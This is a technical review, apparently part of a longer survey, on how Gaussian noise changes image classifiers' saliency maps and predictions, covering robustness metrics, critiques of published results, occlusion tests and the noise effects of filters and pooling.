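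The overlap of the top regions depends heavily on the cut-off. On a 7 by 7 grid, the top 10% is about five positions, and replacing one of them lowers the overlap from 100% to 80%. The drop is the same whether the new position is next to the old one or across the picture. The shift in a map's centre does depend on this distance. The centre's horizontal coordinate is Σ iL(i, j) / Σ L(i, j), where i is the column, and the vertical coordinate uses the row j in place of i. But if a map has two bright regions, its centre may lie on an empty patch between them.

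Measuring the share of saliency inside the object requires an outline of the object or at least a bounding box, and a box includes some background. The pointing game is a simpler test of whether the map's highest point lies on the object.

### Baselines

A similarity of 0.6 between a clean and a noisy map means little without a baseline. Photographers tend to put the subject near the middle, so even maps of two unrelated photographs overlap. If unrelated maps have an average similarity of s₀ and a clean and noisy pair has s, the fraction of the image-specific similarity that survives the noise is

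(s − s₀) / (1 − s₀).

If the saliency maps of a clean image and its noisy version have similarity s = 0.6, and maps of unrelated images have average similarity s₀ = 0.5, the baseline-corrected similarity (s − s₀)/(1 − s₀) is only 0.2. The unrelated pairs should come from the same network, saliency method and layer, and preferably from the same class, because maps of two foxes may be more alike than maps of a fox and a teapot.

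A second baseline replaces the network's trained weights with random numbers. If the saliency maps change little, they mostly reflect edges and other features of the image, and their stability under noise reveals little about what the network learned. Sarkar and colleagues point out that this check does not test robustness to changes in the image, so it can only supplement the noise test.

Baselines can also show that a low correlation is meaningful. *Grad-CAM* compared its maps with records of where people looked to answer 1,374 questions about pictures. The average rank correlation was 0.136, which was low but statistically significantly higher than the zero expected from random maps.

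### A comparison of six methods

Sarkar and colleagues measured how well class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, withstand noise. They took 1,000 images from each of five datasets: ImageNet, pet breeds, cats and dogs, skin lesions and Caltech-101. They ran the images through four networks trained on ImageNet (ResNet-50, VGG-19, Inception-v3 and a vision transformer) and generated maps with the six methods described above.

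Their procedure divides each clean image into segments of similar colour and keeps these segments for all its noisy copies. It averages each map over every segment and ranks the segments from brightest to dimmest. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) then compares the clean ranking with the noisy one:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) × (segments found in the top d of both rankings) / d,

summed over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on, with p = 0.9. The top segments count most. Sarkar and colleagues describe the weighting at p = 0.9 as nearly uniform, but the comparison at d = 50 gets less than 1% of the weight of the comparison at d = 1.

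They calculate two quantities from these overlaps. Consistency is the median RBO over the noisy copies whose predicted class did not change. Responsiveness measures how well the RBO separates copies whose predicted class changed from those whose class did not. It is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen copy from the first group has a lower RBO than one from the second, so perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The final score is consistency times responsiveness.

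These are the scores on ImageNet under Gaussian noise:

| Network | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Eigen-CAM | HiResCAM | XGrad-CAM | Ablation-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.374 | 0.419 | 0.215 | 0.344 | 0.236 | 0.210 |
| VGG-19 | 0.379 | 0.426 | 0.218 | 0.351 | 0.241 | 0.220 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.382 | 0.428 | 0.222 | 0.351 | 0.245 | 0.224 |
| Vision transformer | 0.412 | 0.468 | 0.236 | 0.368 | 0.258 | 0.232 |

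Sarkar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM++ is the most robust method and that Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM are the least robust. They consider the transformer's maps less stable because its scores vary more, although its average score is the highest for every method. Results on the other datasets were almost the same. For example, Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 scored between 0.374 on ImageNet and 0.386 on skin lesions.

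### Problems with the scores

A saliency map that doesn't depend on the image can score well on this metric. A map that always shows the same bright spot in the middle has a consistency of 1 and a responsiveness of 0.5, because it can't separate changed from unchanged predictions. Its score is therefore 0.5, higher than every score in the table. Using 2 × AUC − 1 for responsiveness would fix this, because a method at chance level would then score zero.

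Eigen-CAM scored only 0.215, although Sarkar and colleagues describe its maps as almost invariant under noise and nearly indistinguishable whether or not the class changed. Maps like that should come close to this case and score near 0.5. Since a fitted classifier normally has an AUC of at least 0.5, Eigen-CAM's consistency can be no more than 0.43, which would mean that its segment rankings changed a great deal. Sarkar and colleagues do report in their appendix that Eigen-CAM generally had low overlaps, which contradicts their description of the maps. They publish only the products of consistency and responsiveness, so readers can't tell which factor was low.

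The low scores aren't the result of stopping the sum in the RBO formula too early. With only m segments, the overlap can't exceed 1 − 0.9^m, even for identical rankings. That limit is 0.65 for ten segments, and it would take about five to limit the overlap to 0.43. But one of the three segmentation methods was set to produce about 120 segments, where the limit is practically 1, and its scores differed from the others by only about 0.001. Some of the single-image examples also have overlaps of up to 0.855, which requires at least 19 segments. Kendall's and Spearman's rank correlations, which have no such limit, were just as low or lower.

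Other results suggest errors in the published numbers:

- The scores at medium and high noise (σ of about 0.077 and 0.1) are identical to three decimals for all six methods, and the same is true of every other kind of distortion.
- Poisson noise has no strength setting in the study, yet Eigen-CAM scores 0.755 under "low" Poisson noise and 0.220 under "medium".
- A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks has exactly the same average scores as the ordinary one, although its weights are different.

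The scores for ResNet-50 also conflict with the definitions of the methods. The gradient in its last layer is the same at every position, so averaging the gradients (Grad-CAM), averaging them with extra weight on strong responses (XGrad-CAM) and multiplying position by position (HiResCAM) all produce the same map. The three methods should therefore have the same score, but the published scores are 0.374, 0.236 and 0.344. Inception-v3 ends in the same way and shows the same discrepancy.

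Because of these problems, the study does not establish that Grad-CAM++ is more stable than Grad-CAM, or that Eigen-CAM is less stable. Its approach of separating noisy copies by whether the prediction changed is still worth reusing to relate map changes to flips, as long as researchers report the overlap for both groups and state the target class. Sarkar and colleagues' formulas do not specify a target class, and the software they adapted uses the current prediction by default. If they kept that setting, some of the map changes after a flip came from the change of target class.

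### Maps at eight noise levels

An earlier experiment covered a much wider range of noise. In *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI*, Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot (2022) made five noisy copies of each of 50 photographs at each of eight noise levels, using only photographs that a ResNet-50 classified correctly. They set the levels so that 95% of the noise values would fall within 25, 50 and so on up to 200 grey levels of zero, which corresponds to σ from about 0.05 to 0.39. The network was trained on SALICON, a set of everyday scenes with records of where people looked, so its classes differ from ImageNet's.

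One research group compared Grad-CAM with two of its own methods. One of these, FEM, marks unusually strong responses in the last layer and uses neither gradients nor a target class. To measure how much the maps changed, the group divided the Euclidean distance between the clean and noisy maps by the distance between the clean and noisy images. This ratio levelled off as the noise grew for all three methods, and it varied least from image to image for FEM. The results were similar whether or not the noise changed the predicted label.

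That last result is relevant to responsiveness. If saliency maps change about as much when the prediction flips as when it doesn't, the amount of map change is a poor indicator of a flip, and its AUC should be near 0.5. However, the result comes from only 50 photographs, and the similarity is between average curves.

The ratio is hard to interpret because the distance between the images keeps growing with σ, apart from the effect of clipping, while the distance between two rescaled maps has an upper limit. If a map changed completely at the lowest noise level and then stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about an eighth of its initial value by the highest level, and the method would appear to become more stable. Plotting the distance between the maps on its own avoids this problem.

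Zhukov and colleagues also measured how well each noisy map agreed with where people looked. For Grad-CAM maps of images that kept their label, the ratio correlated with two measures of this agreement, at 0.55 and 0.75. They conclude that the ratio can replace human data when none exist. But a high ratio means that the map changed a lot for a given amount of noise, so the positive correlations mean that less stable maps tended to agree better with where people looked, which doesn't support using stability as a sign of quality.

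### Why noise moves a map

Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, argue that noise not only makes each position in a saliency map a little brighter or dimmer but also moves the bright regions. For convolutional networks, they support this by tracing the noise through the layers.

A convolutional filter turns independent Gaussian noise of level σ into Gaussian noise of level s = σ‖K‖, where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the filter's squared weights. The result usually goes through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. If the value before the ReLU is z without noise, the average output with noise η is

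E[max(0, z + η)] = zΦ(z/s) + sφ(z/s),

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative form. This average is positive even if z is negative. With z = −1 and s = 1, for example, the clean output is zero, but noise produces a positive output in 16% of draws, and the average over all draws is 0.083. A gradient can pass backwards through a ReLU only when its output is positive. Noise therefore opens paths that were closed on the clean image, and the map can highlight regions that had nothing to do with the clean prediction.

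Max pooling adds a second effect because it sends the whole gradient back to the position of the largest value in each window. If two positions in a window have clean values of 1.0 and 0.6, and each receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the second position has the larger noisy value in about 17% of draws and receives the gradient instead.

The ReLU formula is exact, but Essafouri and colleagues give only a verbal argument connecting it to moving regions in the saliency map. They call the analysis "diagnostic rather than formal" and do not calculate how far a map should move. A single pooling window can shift a gradient by only a position or two, so a long shift would require many such changes to add up.

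The argument applies mainly to input gradients, which are backpropagated through every layer. Grad-CAM backpropagates only to the last convolutional layer, and on ResNet-50 its gradients are constant for a fixed target class. Noise can still change a Grad-CAM map on that network, as in the fox example, but only by changing the feature maps. Input gradients of VGG-19 would be a better test of the pooling effect, because VGG-19 has five max-pooling layers and ResNet-50 has one.

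Essafouri and colleagues tested their idea on a weather-forecasting network by computing how its rain forecast for Paris depended on high-altitude wind over France, using 100 rainy events from 2023. With noise of up to 0.4 times the wind's range of values, the forecast error grew by less than 1%, but the centre of the saliency map moved by 10 to 15 km on average. The map's highest point moved by up to about 32 km, and by 115 km when the network made five forecasts, each based on the one before.

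This shows that a map can move while the output hardly changes. The small forecast error is less surprising, though, because they added noise to only one of the network's 21 input variables. A shift of 10 to 15 km is also only four to six points on a 512 by 640 grid. The network shrinks its grids with strided convolutions, so its results can't confirm the explanation based on max pooling. None of these studies reports the same measurement for an ImageNet classifier, though it would need only the centre formula and a set of noisy copies of the images.

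### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad was designed to make speckled input gradients easier to read. It adds Gaussian noise to the image N times, computes an input gradient for each copy and averages them:

M(x) = (1/N) Σ ∇y(x + ηᵢ), with ηᵢ drawn from N(0, τ²I).

Essafouri and colleagues used 20 copies, with τ set to 0.2 times the input's range. Speckles that differ between copies partly cancel, while regions that are bright in most copies remain.

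SmoothGrad is a poor choice for measuring how noise changes a saliency map, because it already uses noisy copies of the image to compute the clean map. If the test adds noise at σ = 0.1 and SmoothGrad adds its own at τ = 0.2, the network receives noise of 0.2 for the clean map and √(0.1² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.224 for the noisy one, ignoring clipping. Because these noise levels are similar, the maps will probably look stable even if adding a little noise to the clean image would completely change an ordinary gradient map.

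Averaging also hides movement. If a bright spot shifts left in half the copies and equally far right in the other half, the average is a wider, dimmer patch with the same centre. To avoid this, Essafouri and colleagues propose a different average, the Wasserstein barycentre. It treats each map as a pile of sand and finds the pile that takes the least total work to rearrange into all the others, which averages positions as well as brightness. On the weather data, the pattern of the resulting map was about 21 times less sensitive to noise than SmoothGrad's, but took roughly twice as long to compute. The method may help a forecaster who wants one readable map, but it has the same drawback as SmoothGrad for measuring the effect of noise, because it also combines the noisy copies before they are compared.

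An experimenter can avoid both problems by computing a map for each noisy copy, comparing it with the map of the original image, and then averaging the changes. In the example of the spot that lands left or right, every copy would show a displacement, and so would the average.

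## Testing whether the classifier uses different regions

A saliency map might highlight a fox's face in a clean photograph and its tail in a noisy copy. The classifier may now depend on the tail, or the noise may have disturbed only the map. To find out which, an experimenter has to alter parts of the image and measure how the class score or accuracy changes.

### Two readings of a changed map

Even faint random noise can greatly change some importance maps. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet classified correctly and randomly raised or lowered every pixel by a fixed amount. With a step of 8 grey levels (a standard deviation of about 0.03 on the 0 to 1 scale), fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels stayed in the top 1,000. This held for input gradients and two related methods, integrated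 gradients and DeepLIFT, which measure importance relative to a reference image. The predicted class stayed the same and the network's confidence barely changed.

The maps had not changed completely, since two unrelated sets of 1,000 pixels in a 224-by-224 image would share only about 2% of their pixels. According to the appendix, the random steps disturbed small local patches but left the overall shape of the maps largely intact, so someone comparing the maps by eye might have seen no shift.

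*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) argues that an explanation can be valid around a point only if it stays roughly constant nearby, so it attributes unstable explanations to the explanation method. Ghorbani and colleagues attribute them to the network instead. The input gradient is correct for both the clean and the altered image, so if the two gradients differ, the network responds differently to small pixel changes in the two images.

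A small invented network shows how both views can be right. Let its "red fox" score be

max(0, u) + max(0, v),

where u is computed from the face and v from the tail. On the clean photograph, u = 2 and v = −0.1. The gradient passes only through the face term, so the map shows the face alone. Noise then raises v to 0.1 and leaves u at 2. The tail term now passes the gradient too, and if the two parts have similar weights, the tail becomes as bright as the face. But the tail contributes only 0.1 to a score of 2.1, and covering it would lower the score by about 5%. The gradient is correct in both images, yet the classifier hardly depends on the tail.

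Random noise can therefore change a gradient map much more than it changes the score. Write g for the gradient of the score and H for the matrix of its second derivatives. To a first approximation, noise η changes the score by g·η and the map by Hη, as Ghorbani and colleagues note. For Gaussian noise, the change in score is a single random number with standard deviation σ‖g‖. The root-mean-square length of the change in the map is σ‖H‖, where ‖H‖ is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries of H. Curvature in every direction adds to the change in the map, while only the noise along g affects the score. (In a network built from ReLUs, the second derivatives are zero except at the kinks, so the noise acts by pushing units across them, as in the fox example.)

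Training also affects how stable a network's maps are. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) compared input-gradient maps from networks with ordinary training and networks with adversarial training, which uses images altered to cause errors. They used three datasets, including ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They added Gaussian noise that left the prediction unchanged and measured the structural similarity between the maps for the clean and noisy images. As the noise grew, the ordinary networks' maps deteriorated rapidly, while those of the adversarially trained networks deteriorated less. The explanation method was the same for both, so the difference must come from the networks.

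Bhusal and colleagues also derive a bound on how much the map can change for a single-layer network, S = h(w·x). This network's gradient map is h′(w·x)w, so noise can brighten or dim the whole map but can't move the bright regions. The bound explains why smoother networks have steadier gradients, but it doesn't address movement of the highlighted region, which requires a network with at least two units, like the one in the fox example.

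### Maps that survive randomised weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied the random-weights baseline to Inception-v3, randomizing one layer after another from the output back. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the input gradient that discards negative values at each ReLU, hardly changed even when every weight was random. The same was true of Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM. Maps from both methods looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that involves no training.

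If an edge-like map changes under noise, it is probably because the noise adds edges to the picture. The change is then unrelated to which regions the classifier uses, so an experimenter should rule out methods that produce edge-like maps before starting.

Input gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. They also passed a second test, in which Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The maps of that network differed from those of a network trained on the real labels. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) similarly found that all the tested methods that leave gradients unmodified were sensitive to random weights. Researchers still use the test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to the maps of a new transformer.

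The result can depend on the similarity measure. When Adebayo and colleagues used structural similarity, Grad-CAM's maps before and after randomisation were about as similar as those of the methods that failed. For integrated gradients, the rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately with signed values but stayed high with absolute values. The outline of the bird in their example was still visible after they randomised several blocks of layers.

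A map that passes the test depends on the classifier's weights, but it may not mark the regions the classifier needs. An input gradient can also pass even when very little noise changes which pixels it ranks highest.

### Covering the marked regions

One can test directly whether a region matters by removing it. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) uses this idea in a saliency method that searches for the parts of an image whose alteration most affects the output. To test whether a change in the saliency map reflects a change in the regions the classifier uses, an experimenter can cover the region marked by each map, in both the clean image and the noisy copy, and record how far the score for the original class falls.

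The table gives invented results for the fox, whose map moved from the face to the tail.

| Image | Region covered | Fall in score if the classifier now uses the tail | Fall in score if only the map moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Face | 6 | 6 |
| Clean | Tail | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy | Face | 1 | 4 |
| Noisy | Tail | 3 | 1 |

On the clean image, the tail accounts for about 14% of the combined fall. On the noisy copy, it accounts for 75% if the classifier now uses the tail and 20% if only the map moved. Shares are easier to compare than the falls themselves because noise usually lowers the score, leaving it less room to fall. The test must also cover the regions in the clean image, because the classifier may have been using the tail all along without the clean map showing it.

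The two regions should have the same area, and any overlap between them should be left out. A random region of that size provides a baseline. Filling a region with flat grey adds edges, and in a noisy copy the patch would be the only smooth area unless the same noise is added to it. Blurring is gentler but can also change the prediction. In Tan, Renkhoff and colleagues' *NoiseCAM* (2023), VGG-16 classified a clean photograph of a space shuttle correctly, but classified it as a matchstick after the whole image was slightly blurred.

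Covering one region at a time can also miss regions that duplicate each other's evidence. If the fox's face and tail are each enough for "red fox", covering either one has little effect, and the calculation would give a ratio of two numbers near zero instead of the 75% and 20% shares. Covering both and then uncovering only one would reveal the duplication.

In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) used ImageNet photographs with outlined parts and greyed out single attributes of an object, such as a dog's ears or a car's wheels. According to the supplement, accuracy fell by less than 1% for most combinations of model and attribute, and the largest average drop from removing one attribute was about 3.5%, in ResNets trained with CLIP. They conclude that these attributes are not very important to the classifiers. But a dog without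 ears still has a snout and fur, so the same result would also be expected if the classifiers use several attributes and can do without any one of them.

Removal tests can also check whether a stable map finds the pixels that matter to the classifier. Bhusal and colleagues used ROAD, a test that removes the pixels a map ranks highest and measures how quickly accuracy falls. On ImageNette, input-gradient maps scored 0.13 for both the ordinary and the adversarially trained network (higher is better). The adversarially trained network's maps were much more stable under noise, but no better at finding the pixels that mattered. The score for integrated gradients did rise, from 0.33 to 0.40. Each type of map has only one score per network, and separate scores for clean and noisy maps would show whether the maps become less accurate as noise grows.

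### Noise on the object or on the background

An experimenter who knows where the object is can test reliance without a saliency map. The photographs of Moayeri and colleagues form a dataset called RIVAL10, with 26,484 ImageNet images grouped into ten broad classes such as bird, ship and truck. Paid workers outlined the object in each image. If m is a mask with the value 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, and n is Gaussian noise at level σ, the two test images are

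x_fg = clip(x + n·m) and x_bg = clip(x + n·(1 − m)),

with noise only on the object (the foreground) in x_fg and only on the background in x_bg. A classifier that depends mainly on the object should make more mistakes on x_fg.

Some classifiers resist all noise better than others, so the raw gap in accuracy would be hard to compare. Moayeri and colleagues therefore divide it by the largest gap possible at the classifier's average accuracy. With a_fg and a_bg for the accuracies on the two kinds of image and ā for their mean, the relative foreground sensitivity is

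RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā)).

It runs from −1 to 1, and positive values mean that noise on the object lowers accuracy more. The table shows its values for invented accuracies.

| Accuracy with noise on the object (%) | Accuracy with noise on the background (%) | Gap in points | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98.5 | 99.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 95 | 5 | 0.33 |
| 60 | 80 | 20 | 0.33 |
| 45 | 55 | 10 | 0.10 |

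When both accuracies are close to 100%, a one-point gap between them can produce the highest RFS in the table. Small errors at low noise can therefore easily distort RFS, so it is best read alongside the two accuracies.

Moayeri and colleagues tested ResNets and vision transformers trained in several ways. They kept the pretrained weights and fitted only a new final layer for the ten classes. Every model then exceeded 90% accuracy on clean images. They added noise at seven levels from σ = 30/255 to 210/255 (0.12 to 0.82), drawing it ten times for each image, region and level. The lowest level matches severity 2 of ImageNet-C, and four of the seven exceed ImageNet-C's maximum, so an average over all seven mostly reflects very heavy noise.

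On average, the models were more sensitive to noise on the object than on the background, but there were many exceptions. Background noise often did more harm for photographs of ships, which the networks seem to recognize using water and coastlines. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of any group, much lower than that of ordinary ResNets. Training without class labels, as in CLIP, also tended to lower RFS. Among vision transformers, those with 32-pixel patches had a lower RFS than those with 16-pixel patches.

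The change in RFS with σ comes closest to measuring an attention shift. As the noise grew, RFS stayed mostly stable in ResNets but rose in transformers. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that transformers can adjust their attention to each region according to the level of corruption. The formula itself doesn't create such a rise as accuracy falls from near 100% to 50%, because RFS would fall over that range if the gap stayed constant.

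However, one region is always clean in this test. A transformer may ignore a noisy background when the object is clean, but not rely more on the object when the whole image is noisy. To test that, an experimenter could add noise at σ = 0.2 everywhere, then raise it to 0.3 in one region at a time. Variances add, so the extra noise needs a standard deviation of √(0.3² − 0.2²) ≈ 0.22. Repeating the test from several starting levels would show whether the object or the background becomes more important as the overall noise grows.

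Using the same σ in both regions also adds more total noise to the larger one. In the supplement, Moayeri and colleagues repeated the experiment with noise of equal Euclidean length in both regions, from 25 to 200, and found nearly the same trends. For a region that covers half of a 224×224-pixel image, those lengths correspond to σ of about 0.09 to 0.73.

Moayeri and colleagues also greyed out the backgrounds entirely. Adversarially trained ResNets and ResNets trained with SimCLR, another method that uses no labels, lost the most accuracy. Some of that loss could come from the final layer, which had not been trained on grey backgrounds, so they refitted it on such images. After that, only the transformers classified the grey-background images without losing much accuracy, which suggests that in the other networks the grey background had also damaged the features computed from the object.

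The same study compared these results with Grad-CAM. The highlighted regions overlapped the object to a similar degree across models, despite large differences in RFS. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS, yet their maps aligned well with the object. According to the supplement, good alignment may not always imply high sensitivity to noise on the object. A Grad-CAM map that stays on the fox as σ rises is therefore weak evidence that the classifier still depends on the fox.

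An object outline can't separate useful background from misleading background. Salient ImageNet, a dataset by Singla and Feizi (2021), labels regions as core if they belong to the object's defining features, or spurious if they merely tend to appear with it. Its masks allow the same test with core and spurious regions instead of object and background. Moayeri and colleagues explain that its makers used saliency maps to help find these regions. Outlines drawn by people, as in RIVAL10, are therefore a more independent check on whether a saliency map is right.

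### Crossing predictions with maps

For each noisy copy, the prediction either stays the same as for the clean photograph or flips, and the map either stays similar to the clean map or changes. Counting all four combinations at each noise level shows how often flips and map changes occur together, which an average flip probability and an average map similarity would not. The counts below are invented, for 1,000 photographs with one noisy copy of each at every noise level. A map counts as changed if its similarity to the clean map, corrected for the similarity of unrelated maps, is below 0.5. Both maps use the clean prediction as the target class.

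| σ | Prediction kept, map similar | Prediction kept, map changed | Prediction flipped, map similar | Prediction flipped, map changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 880 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| 0.10 | 720 | 140 | 50 | 90 |
| 0.20 | 380 | 220 | 90 | 310 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 90 | 100 | 750 |

At σ = 0.2, the 220 photographs that kept their prediction but changed their map are the best candidates for a covering test, which can show in how many of them the classifier used different evidence. In the 90 photographs whose prediction changed but whose map stayed similar, the classifier may have used the same region but classified it differently, for example as a coyote's face. Noise may also have raised the score of another class without affecting the evidence for "red fox".

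The table also shows that the two changes tended to occur together at σ = 0.2. The map changed in 310 of 400 flipped copies (78%) and in 220 of 600 unflipped ones (37%). Zhukov and colleagues' results would suggest equal percentages, in which case a changed map would carry no information about whether the prediction had flipped.

Many studies analyse only the images whose prediction stays the same under noise. This keeps the target class fixed, so any change in the map occurred without a change in prediction, but it also excludes the most fragile images. In the invented table, 60% of the unflipped copies at σ = 0.4 have a changed map, compared with 84% of all copies, so analysing only the unflipped copies would underestimate how often noise changes the map.

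The set of images that keep their prediction also differs between noise levels. Suppose that the 150 photographs that kept their prediction at σ = 0.4 had also kept it at σ = 0.2, and that only 15 of them had changed maps at the lower level. For those photographs, the share of changed maps rises from 10% to 60%. If each level instead includes every photograph that kept its prediction there, the share rises only from 37% to 60%, because the photographs whose predictions change between the two levels raise the share at σ = 0.2 and are then excluded at σ = 0.4. Following one fixed group through all the levels avoids this problem, and reporting the flipped copies as well shows what the group leaves out.

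Ghorbani and colleagues started from correctly classified images and reported maps for copies that kept their label. Bhusal and colleagues chose 1,000 images per dataset that three differently trained networks all classified correctly. On ImageNette, the networks' accuracies were 96.3%, 70.8% and 66.6%, so at least 31% of the images that the most accurate network got right were ineligible. The comparison between networks is fair because it uses the same images for each, but how stable the ordinary network's maps are on its other images is unknown, and they may well be less stable.

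### Whether maps change before predictions

Map changes could serve as a warning if they regularly came before errors. However, map similarity can fall as soon as there is any noise, while a label changes only when the image crosses a decision boundary, so finding that similarity falls first is not surprising. A fairer comparison uses the noise level at which accuracy has fallen halfway from its clean value to chance, and the level at which the corrected map similarity has fallen to one half.

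The miniImageNet results in *ANROT-HELANet* are too coarse to test whether a classifier uses different regions under noise. The attention maps appeared to shift one noise level before accuracy fell. With training on noisy images, accuracy went from 88.0% at σ = 0.15 to 84.3% at σ = 0.20. But the maps came from only four photographs, and the shift was judged by eye. Another passage reports a 10.2% drop at σ = 0.15, which doesn't match the paper's accuracy table. The network also chose among only five classes after seeing five examples of each, so an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes could start to fail at quite a different noise level.

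Two studies tested VGG-16 on ordinary ImageNet classes. In *Exploring Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks* (2023), Renkhoff, Tan and colleagues picked five images from each class and found adversarial perturbations for 48% of these images. For each perturbation, they generated Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. They scaled the perturbations from a quarter to four times their original strength and used cosine similarity to compare clean and altered heat maps at every convolutional layer. Gaussian noise changed the maps less than adversarial noise did, and the changes were generally larger in deeper layers. Gaussian noise did not necessarily cause a wrong prediction, which Tan and colleagues also observed in their follow-up study.

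These results support the claim that VGG-16's maps can change while its prediction stays the same, but they don't establish which changes first as noise increases. The noise level was different for each image, so the results can't be plotted as a curve against σ. The images tested were also unusual, because more than half of the original selection was excluded for having no adversarial perturbation within the permitted size, and the excluded images may have been the most stable. For adversarial noise, the similarity curves at a quarter, twice and four times the original strength were nearly the same, so the map change did not grow steadily with noise strength.

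It is also unclear what the heat maps represent. Renkhoff and colleagues' formula takes the sign of a gradient with respect to a layer's weights, whereas Grad-CAM uses gradients with respect to the layer's feature maps. If they implemented the formula as written, their maps are not standard Grad-CAM maps.

For pretrained ImageNet networks, the evidence that maps change before predicted labels do is strongest for the ranking of individual pixels in gradient maps. Ghorbani and colleagues found that this ranking changed greatly under noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, less than half the lowest noise level in ImageNet-C, while the predicted labels stayed the same. The overall shape of the maps changed little. Whether maps or labels change first may therefore depend on whether the experimenter measures single pixels or broad regions, and only a change in broad regions would suggest that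 the classifier had switched from using the fox to using the wall.

Average curves can't show whether the saliency map changes before the prediction in individual photographs, because the maps may change in one group of photographs and the predictions in another. An experimenter can test this by drawing one noise pattern per photograph, scaling it up in small steps, and recording the σ at which the map first changes and the σ at which the prediction first flips. Repeating this with several patterns would give the share of cases in which the map changed first. To be useful as a warning, the map would also have to predict flips better than the gap between the two highest class scores, which takes less computation and needs no saliency method.

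## Finding why a network fails under noise

Noise in the pixels passes through filters, normalisation and pooling before reaching the class scores. Each of these operations can weaken the noise, let it through or turn it into a systematic shift. To find the cause of a failure, an experimenter can run a clean image and its noisy copy through the same network, compare the responses after each operation, and then change one operation at a time.

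### The first filters

When independent noise with standard deviation σ passes through a filter, its variance becomes σ²‖K‖², where ‖K‖² is the sum of the squared weights. A k × k averaging filter has k² weights of 1/k² each, so it keeps 1/k² of the variance. At σ = 0.1, a 7 × 7 averaging filter reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.014 and leaves the brightness of a uniform area unchanged.

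A filter tuned to fine detail lets the noise through. For example, a 3 × 3 filter might subtract the average of the eight neighbours from the centre pixel. Its squared weights add up to 1 + 8 × (1/8)² = 1.125, so noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 comes out at 0.106. The filter's response to faint texture, such as fur, may be only a few hundredths, so the noise obscures it.

Kim and colleagues proved a general version of the averaging result. If a filter's response to fine detail falls off quickly enough, and sooner for larger filters, a filter of size k keeps at most C/k² of the noise variance, for some constant C. Doubling the filter size then cuts the noise variance to about a quarter. They checked the assumption on averaging and Gaussian-blur filters, but the filters a network learns need not behave like either. The theorem also covers only the noise, and a larger filter may remove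 useful detail too. That may be why transformers with 32-pixel patches were no more accurate under noise than their 16-pixel counterparts in the survey of 1,174 models.

They also trained ResNet-50 from scratch with different filter sizes and input resolutions on five photo datasets (pets, general objects, aircraft, birds and cars). They added noise only during testing. Larger filters in the first layer and smaller images both improved accuracy under noise, and errors tended to fall roughly with the square of either change.

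The resolution result is odd if the noise was added after resizing. Doubling an image's width and height replaces each pixel with four noisy ones. Averaging each block of four would halve the noise, so the larger image contains at least as much information as the smaller one at the same σ. A network that does worse on the larger image has not learned this averaging, presumably because clean training images didn't require it.

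To find which first-layer filters cause an error, an experimenter can divide the noise in each filter's output by the spread of its clean responses. For the filters with the highest ratios, the experimenter then replaces the noisy responses with the clean responses to the same photograph. If this restores the correct prediction, noise in those filters caused the error.

Accuracy also depends on whether the noise affects each pixel's overall intensity or each colour channel separately. Rodner and colleagues added intensity noise to flower photographs, and at a standard deviation of 16 grey levels (about 0.06), AlexNet's accuracy fell from 87.0% to 43.6%. Separate noise in each channel reduced accuracy less, as expected if many filters sum the channels.

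### Pooling

Suppose the four responses in a 2 × 2 pooling window are equal on the clean image and each receives independent noise with variance σ². Average pooling returns the correct value on average, with a mean squared error of 0.25σ². Max pooling picks the response that the noise has raised most, so its output is too high by 1.03σ on average, and its mean squared error is about 1.55σ². Kim and colleagues give the theory and a matching simulation. For a 3 × 3 window, the mean squared errors are 0.11σ² for average pooling and 2.56σ² for max pooling.

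Most of the error in max pooling is a constant shift. In the 2 × 2 case, the squared bias is 1.06σ² and the variance is 0.49σ², less than the variance of a single noisy response. A later layer could subtract the shift if σ were known, but a network trained on clean images has no such correction.

The advantage of averaging also depends on the pooled responses being equal. If one response is 1 and the other three are 0, average pooling returns 0.25 with a noise standard deviation of σ/2, while max pooling returns about 1 with a standard deviation of σ, as long as σ is small. Max pooling then has twice the signal-to-noise ratio. In a real network, neighbouring filters overlap, so their noise is correlated. This makes both the benefit of averaging and the bias of the maximum smaller than in the theorem.

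Kim and colleagues tested the theory by changing only the pooling after ResNet-50's first filters. They compared max pooling, average pooling and keeping one fixed response from each window. The table gives accuracy (%) on noisy test images, averaged over five training runs.

| Photographs | Max pooling | One fixed response | Average pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 41.8 | 42.3 | 49.3 |
| General objects | 57.2 | 56.7 | 60.8 |
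| Aircraft | 27.3 | 24.7 | 43.1 |
| Birds | 26.1 | 25.6 | 26.8 |
| Cars | 42.2 | 46.9 | 51.2 |

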